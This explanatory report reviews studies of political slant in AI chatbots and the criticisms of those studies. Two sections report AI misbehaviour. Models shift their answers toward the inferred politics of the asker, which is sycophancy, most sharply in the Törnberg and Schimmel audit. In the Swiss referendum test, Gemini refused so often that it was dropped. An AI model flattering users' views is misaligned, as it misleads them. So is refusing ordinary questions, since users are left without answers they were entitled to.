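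The study appears in the press coverage but not in the order, the budget office's guidance, the America First report or the Lawler–Gottheimer letter. The researchers offered it to policymakers as a tool, but nothing in these documents suggests that anyone in government has used it.

### Who should judge slant

Hall agrees with the administration that political slant in AI is a real problem, but wants neither officials nor companies to decide what counts as slanted. In the essay *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall objects that the administration's effort came without guidance on how to measure ideological bias or how to avoid "sliding into government censorship". Anthropic and OpenAI had recently published tests of their own models. Hall calls these tests serious and thoughtful, but compares the companies to students grading their own exams. A model may be unable to detect a bias it acquired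 in training, and the public is unlikely to trust a company's assessment of its own product.

Hall would base a model's default stance on the judgments of ordinary Americans. Outside organizations could check whether companies are open about their methods, but should not tell companies how to settle disputed questions. Companies would still have considerable power, since they would probably pay for the surveys and would decide what to change afterward. The proposal also would not answer Markey's objection if a federal agency required a good survey score before buying a model, because the government would still be using its contracts to influence what chatbots say.

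### What happens when people hear that a chatbot is biased

Burtell worries about slant because chatbots can change minds. "AI is persuasive, and it also leans left", Burtell said in Fox News' *Researchers discover AI can influence opinions on politics*. But the public argument about slant may make chatbots less persuasive. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested this with 2,144 Americans in December 2025 and January 2026. Each participant held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control works as its supporters hope.

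Each participant had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which the researchers had instructed to argue truthfully for the economists' view. Beforehand, the researchers randomly divided people into four groups. One group saw no message. Another read that models can have biases, in no particular direction, and that AI companies try to correct them. The other two read that ChatGPT had learned from data skewed toward the party they opposed. The stronger of these two warnings also covered Sam Altman's possible political ties and included a photograph of him, beside Trump for Democrats or beside the Democrat Nancy Pelosi for Republicans.

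Without a warning message, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strong warning it fell by 0.86 points, so the warning reduced persuasion by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The lighter warning reduced it by 23%. The share of people who fully reversed their view dropped from 34.4% to 22.1% with the strong warning. People who saw that warning stayed interested in the conversation, and they wrote and argued more.

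Democrats and Republicans received opposite warnings, and the effect did not differ significantly between them. An accusation of bias can evidently make a chatbot less persuasive whether or not the accusation is right, though the chatbot in the experiment kept most of its persuasive effect. Participants saw the warning immediately before the conversation, and a news story read weeks earlier might have a much smaller effect.

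DiGiuseppe and Robison cite the May 2025 study as evidence that what models write "tends to have a left-wing slant", but omit the word "perceived". In their experiment, the chatbot argued for positions that most economists accept, so people who trusted it less were also less likely to correct a mistake.

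## Objections to the measure, and what later tests found

### When readers take facts for slant

The main objection to measuring perceived slant is that people can read an accurate statement as partisan. If a model writes that vaccines don't cause autism and a reader marks the answer as left-leaning, the rating reflects the reader's politics and isn't evidence of an error. Chinasa Okolo of the Brookings Institution told NPR in July 2025 that some people believe "basic facts with scientific basis are left-leaning" (Michigan Public, *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies*, 2025). In the same story, the computer scientist Talia Ringer said that most examples of "woke" AI cited by conservatives were refusals to confirm conspiracy theories or racist claims.

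Okolo and Ringer were discussing complaints about chatbots in general, not the May 2025 study, and Ringer's description doesn't fit a survey about school vouchers and the death penalty. More specific objections came a year later, after The Washington Post reused the study's questions in its own test. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* warned that on some of the topics the right-leaning position conflicts with scientific consensus. The LessWrong post *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* gives tariffs as an example. Ample evidence shows that tariffs tend to do harm, and most Republicans cited it before Trump, but a model that reports that evidence today sounds like a Democrat.

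The researchers anticipated the objection in the study's longer abstract and gave two replies. One is that their topics are mostly about values, which facts can't settle, though tariffs are a partial exception. But a question can be about values and still not divide the parties, a problem this reply doesn't address. According to the LessWrong post, the questions included whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources, whether it should ban labor unions and whether it needs authoritarianism. Most Republicans would say no to all three, so a model that says no isn't really taking the Democrats' side. Another question was whether government should choose the classes that colleges offer or "academic freedom" should prevail, and this wording makes one answer sound much better than the other.

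The other reply is that Democrats and independents saw the slant too. This is the better argument, because Republicans who dislike a fact have a motive to call it left-wing and Democrats don't. But Democrats may call a statement left-leaning because they recognize it as something their own side says, so both parties could agree that an accurate sentence about tariffs sounds Democratic. Even when an answer is one-sided, agreement about its direction doesn't show what a balanced answer would contain.

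Expectations can also affect ratings. In their persuasion experiment, DiGiuseppe and Robison also asked participants how biased they thought ChatGPT was. Among people who had read no warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say it was biased against their party. The partisan warnings raised that share in both parties, and the gap between them was no longer statistically significant. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) concludes more broadly that user ratings of models reflect expectations at least as much as the models themselves, even after people have used the models.

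The May 2025 study avoids part of this problem because respondents didn't know which model had written an answer. A belief that AI in general leans left could still have pushed every average in the same direction, but it would not explain why OpenAI's models scored further left than Google's, or why a neutrality prompt reduced the slant people saw.

Harrison reported in May 2025 that the researchers planned to test the main objection by studying answers on issues where the facts are clear. Hall thought a just-the-facts tone might itself strike people as biased. The researchers do not appear to have published such a test by December 2026. Hall's later work includes an experiment on the voting advice that chatbots gave during Japan's February 2026 election. Stanford APARC's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* reports that left-leaning policy positions led five models to recommend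 the Japanese Communist Party, and attributes the results to the sources the models could access.

Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots and judged the answers on accuracy, bias and choice of sources. Forum AI found a factual error in nearly 36% of the answers about elections. To learn how often readers mistake accuracy for slant, researchers would need to fact-check a set of answers and have ordinary readers rate the same answers for slant.

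### Other questions and other askers

A model's apparent politics can also depend on the questions and on how a researcher scores the replies. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, compared two tests in Switzerland. The first was Smartvote, a policy questionnaire that candidates for parliament also fill in. Barmettler gave it to 66 models and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the National Council, the larger chamber. The second used 48 federal referenda from March 2021 to March 2026. Nine leading models read summaries from the official voter booklets and had to answer yes or no. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused so often that Barmettler left it out of the comparison.

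The models generally agreed most with left-wing parties and least with right-wing parties on the Smartvote questionnaire, but most of them favored parties in the center on the referenda. Barmettler correlated how far right a party stands with how much a model agrees with it, where −1 means that agreement falls with every step to the right. The average correlation was −0.77 on the questionnaire and +0.34 on the referenda. Agreement with the Social Democrats was 4 percentage points higher than with the Centre party on the questionnaire and 22 points lower on the referenda.

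Politics may not fully explain this large reversal. Many of the referenda probably took place before the models finished training, so the models may have learned the results. GPT-5.4's answers matched the outcome in 47 of 48 votes. If centrist parties win more of these votes than the Social Democrats do, a model that repeats known results will look centrist. Grok 4.20 answered no to 45 of the 48, rejecting progressive and conservative proposals at about the same rate, which Barmettler attributes to an aversion to change.

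*Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), from Sweden's Chalmers University of Technology, describes a test in which six models wrote roughly 148,000 free-form texts on 107 political issues, including analyses, opinion pieces and social media posts. The researchers classified each text as for, against or neutral and compared it with the parties' positions in the 2026 Swedish election. Five of the models usually ended up near the middle, while Grok stood apart on migration, crime and gender. This doesn't contradict the May 2025 study, because the political center is different in Sweden and the United States. A text that treats public health insurance as a given would look moderate in Stockholm and left-leaning in Texas.

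Chatbots' answers also change depending on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, collected 30,990 responses from six models to the Political Compass Test and two sets of questions from the Pew Research Center. When the prompt gave no information about the asker, all six models leaned left. On the 500 survey questions that most divided the parties, their answers were closer to those of Democrats 70% to 77% of the time. When the researchers added a sentence in which the asker identified as a conservative Republican, the figure fell to between 14% and 43%, depending on the model. When the asker was a progressive Democrat, it rose to between 85% and 93%.

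Törnberg and Schimmel think the models treat an unidentified asker as someone who wants a left-leaning answer. They asked the models which option the asker hoped to hear, and the models named the Democratic one 75% of the time. The models also nearly always described the asker as a researcher, pollster or academic. The researchers acknowledge that a model's account of its own behavior is weak evidence of what caused it. They also accept that the models do lean left under the usual prompt, but argue that this describes how a model treats one kind of asker.

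This problem probably affects the May 2025 study less than it affects a quiz, because the study's questions were open-ended. The models' responses often mentioned the multiple-choice format as a sign that a researcher was asking.

### The rerun and the companies' own tests

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall repeated their survey with major models released by late summer 2025. Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that Grok now scored furthest left, as OpenAI's models had in May. Gemini was the only major model that respondents did not see as noticeably left-leaning. Republicans again saw the most slant, but Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five models, and all groups rated unslanted answers higher in quality. The general left lean and Gemini's place near zero were the same in both rounds, but the order of the other companies changed, so a ranking from one round can go out of date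 within months.

That autumn, OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of their own. OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each that ran from charged liberal to charged conservative wording. An AI grader, GPT-5 thinking, scored the answers from 0 to 1, where 0 means no bias. It looked for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- stating political opinions as the model's own
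- covering only one side
- refusing to answer without a good reason

OpenAI gave a worst-case score of 0.138 for o3, which respondents had placed at −0.17 in the May 2025 study, and reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. The models were less objective when answering charged liberal questions than charged conservative ones. OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed any sign of political bias. Most requests to ChatGPT have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in 1,000 were political, 0.01% of all responses would be a tenth of the political ones.

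Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested whether models help both political sides equally. It used 1,350 pairs of prompts, each asking for the same kind of help from opposite positions, such as an argument for the Democrats' health policy and one for the Republicans'. A model that wrote three careful paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses, rating Gemini 2.5 Pro even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, itself in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. The Claude models ran with system instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any system instructions, which may have helped Claude.

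Grok scored 96% on Anthropic's test, which measured whether models write equally good essays for both parties on request. It scored furthest left in the late summer survey, which measured how people saw models' answers to plain questions. These results are compatible because a model can do well on the essays and still recommend the left-leaning policy when someone asks a plain question.

Hall objected that both companies were grading themselves, with AI graders that often disagree with the public. Anthropic had checked for part of this by having GPT-5 regrade a sample. GPT-5 agreed with Claude on 92% of the pairs, compared with 85% agreement in a similar exercise with human graders. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* suggests that where the two models differed, Claude gave more weight to whether both answers had comparable substance and presentation. Claude also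 ranked two competitors slightly above itself, so crude favoritism is unlikely. However, two models can agree because they share a bias, and neither check compared their grades with the judgments of ordinary Americans.

### The Washington Post's test

In June 2026 The Washington Post tested newer models on the questions from the May 2025 study (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). Schaul sorted the answers by hand according to whether they contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both, whereas the Stanford study surveyed readers.

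GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. The Decoder lists the figures for the other five models: 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50% for Arya (from the right-wing social network Gab), 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini presented both sides in the other 93% of its answers. Hall told Schaul it was surprising that the other companies had not caught up with Google. OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings, and Google said it could not reproduce Gemini's few one-sided answers.

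The Post limited each answer to 30 words, about two short sentences, which is too short to both make a case and list the arguments. The limit can make a mild preference look like a complete one, though Gemini's results show that answers this short don't have to be one-sided. Anthropic objected that Claude generally has more room for context when people ask it about politics.

The writer of the LessWrong post reran the test on two of the models, got similar results under the Post's conditions and then relaxed them one at a time. AI graders sorted the new answers. The table shows the share that gave only left-leaning arguments:

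| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80% | 43% |
| No 30-word limit | 62% | 17% |
| No system instructions at all | 34% | 9% |
| No system instructions, fringe questions removed | 16% | 0% |

The writer kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favored the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favored the right-leaning one. Judging by the percentages, 19 of the 30 questions passed.

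These results matter for the May 2025 study too, because Schaul reports that it used the same system instructions as the Post, but with a longer length limit. The instructions were to write at a ninth-grade level and not to give "the essay" a title. The LessWrong writer suspects that the word "essay" encourages a model to argue for one side, though the differences between versions of that sentence were within the margin of error. The study's default answers were therefore not quite what someone typing into ChatGPT would have seen. Because all the models had the same instructions, this objection applies less to the comparison between companies than to the overall size of the slant. The rerun covered later models and counted arguments, so it can't show how much the instructions changed what respondents saw in 2025.

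The lean also persisted under the gentler conditions. On the remaining questions, the AI graders judged 67% of GPT-5.5's answers at least somewhat left of center, but only about 11% solidly left. They judged 81% of Claude's answers even-handed.

### Grok on the right, and the 2026 midterms

*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) tested eight models, including Grok, on 20 role-play scenarios. Each scenario has four stages that put a model under increasing pressure to take a side in a political dispute, such as whether a workplace should unionize. Three AI graders score the values in the replies, and the study combines their scores on a scale from −100 (right) to +100 (left). Seven models averaged between about 25 and 39. Grok averaged −7.8, slightly to the right, but its scores varied so much between scenarios that the result was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

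The scale's zero point is doubtful. When Khetan and Khetan gave the graders a deliberately balanced reply, the graders scored it 15.5, well to the left. Claude's average of 24.8 is only about nine points from that score, so the left lean of the seven models may be smaller than it looks and Grok's right lean larger. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found a similar tendency in models classifying news articles, which often labeled neutral articles as left-leaning. An AI grader with this tendency will exaggerate a left slant, which is a different fault from the leniency one might expect of a company grading itself.

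Some of the change in Grok's results may reflect a real change in the model, since these tests covered different versions. In the Post's test, Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, though it still gave left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones. The Decoder noticed that its answer on transgender rights was entirely right-leaning and matched Elon Musk's public position, and suspected that someone had deliberately adjusted it.

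By October 2026, a newer version of Grok looked firmly Republican when it had to choose a candidate. The research studio Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok named the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT named the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarizes a TechCrunch report. OpenAI replied that the test used its developer interface and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

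A Princeton project tested what people actually see by recruiting 160 ChatGPT users in five states just before the election. They asked the same questions in their own accounts, twice with the chatbot's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI graders found an outright voting recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice (Algorithms+Elections Project, *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, 2026), so Convovo's 97% describes a choice that ChatGPT almost never makes for its users.

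With memory on, ChatGPT's answers in the Princeton study moved toward the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, roughly a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. That is much smaller than the shifts Törnberg and Schimmel produced by adding a single sentence. In their tests, the asker stated their politics and the model had to pick an option, while the Princeton participants asked ordinary questions and ChatGPT could draw only on their earlier conversations. The Princeton results are preliminary. AI graders judged the slant, so the results don't show whether users would have noticed it.
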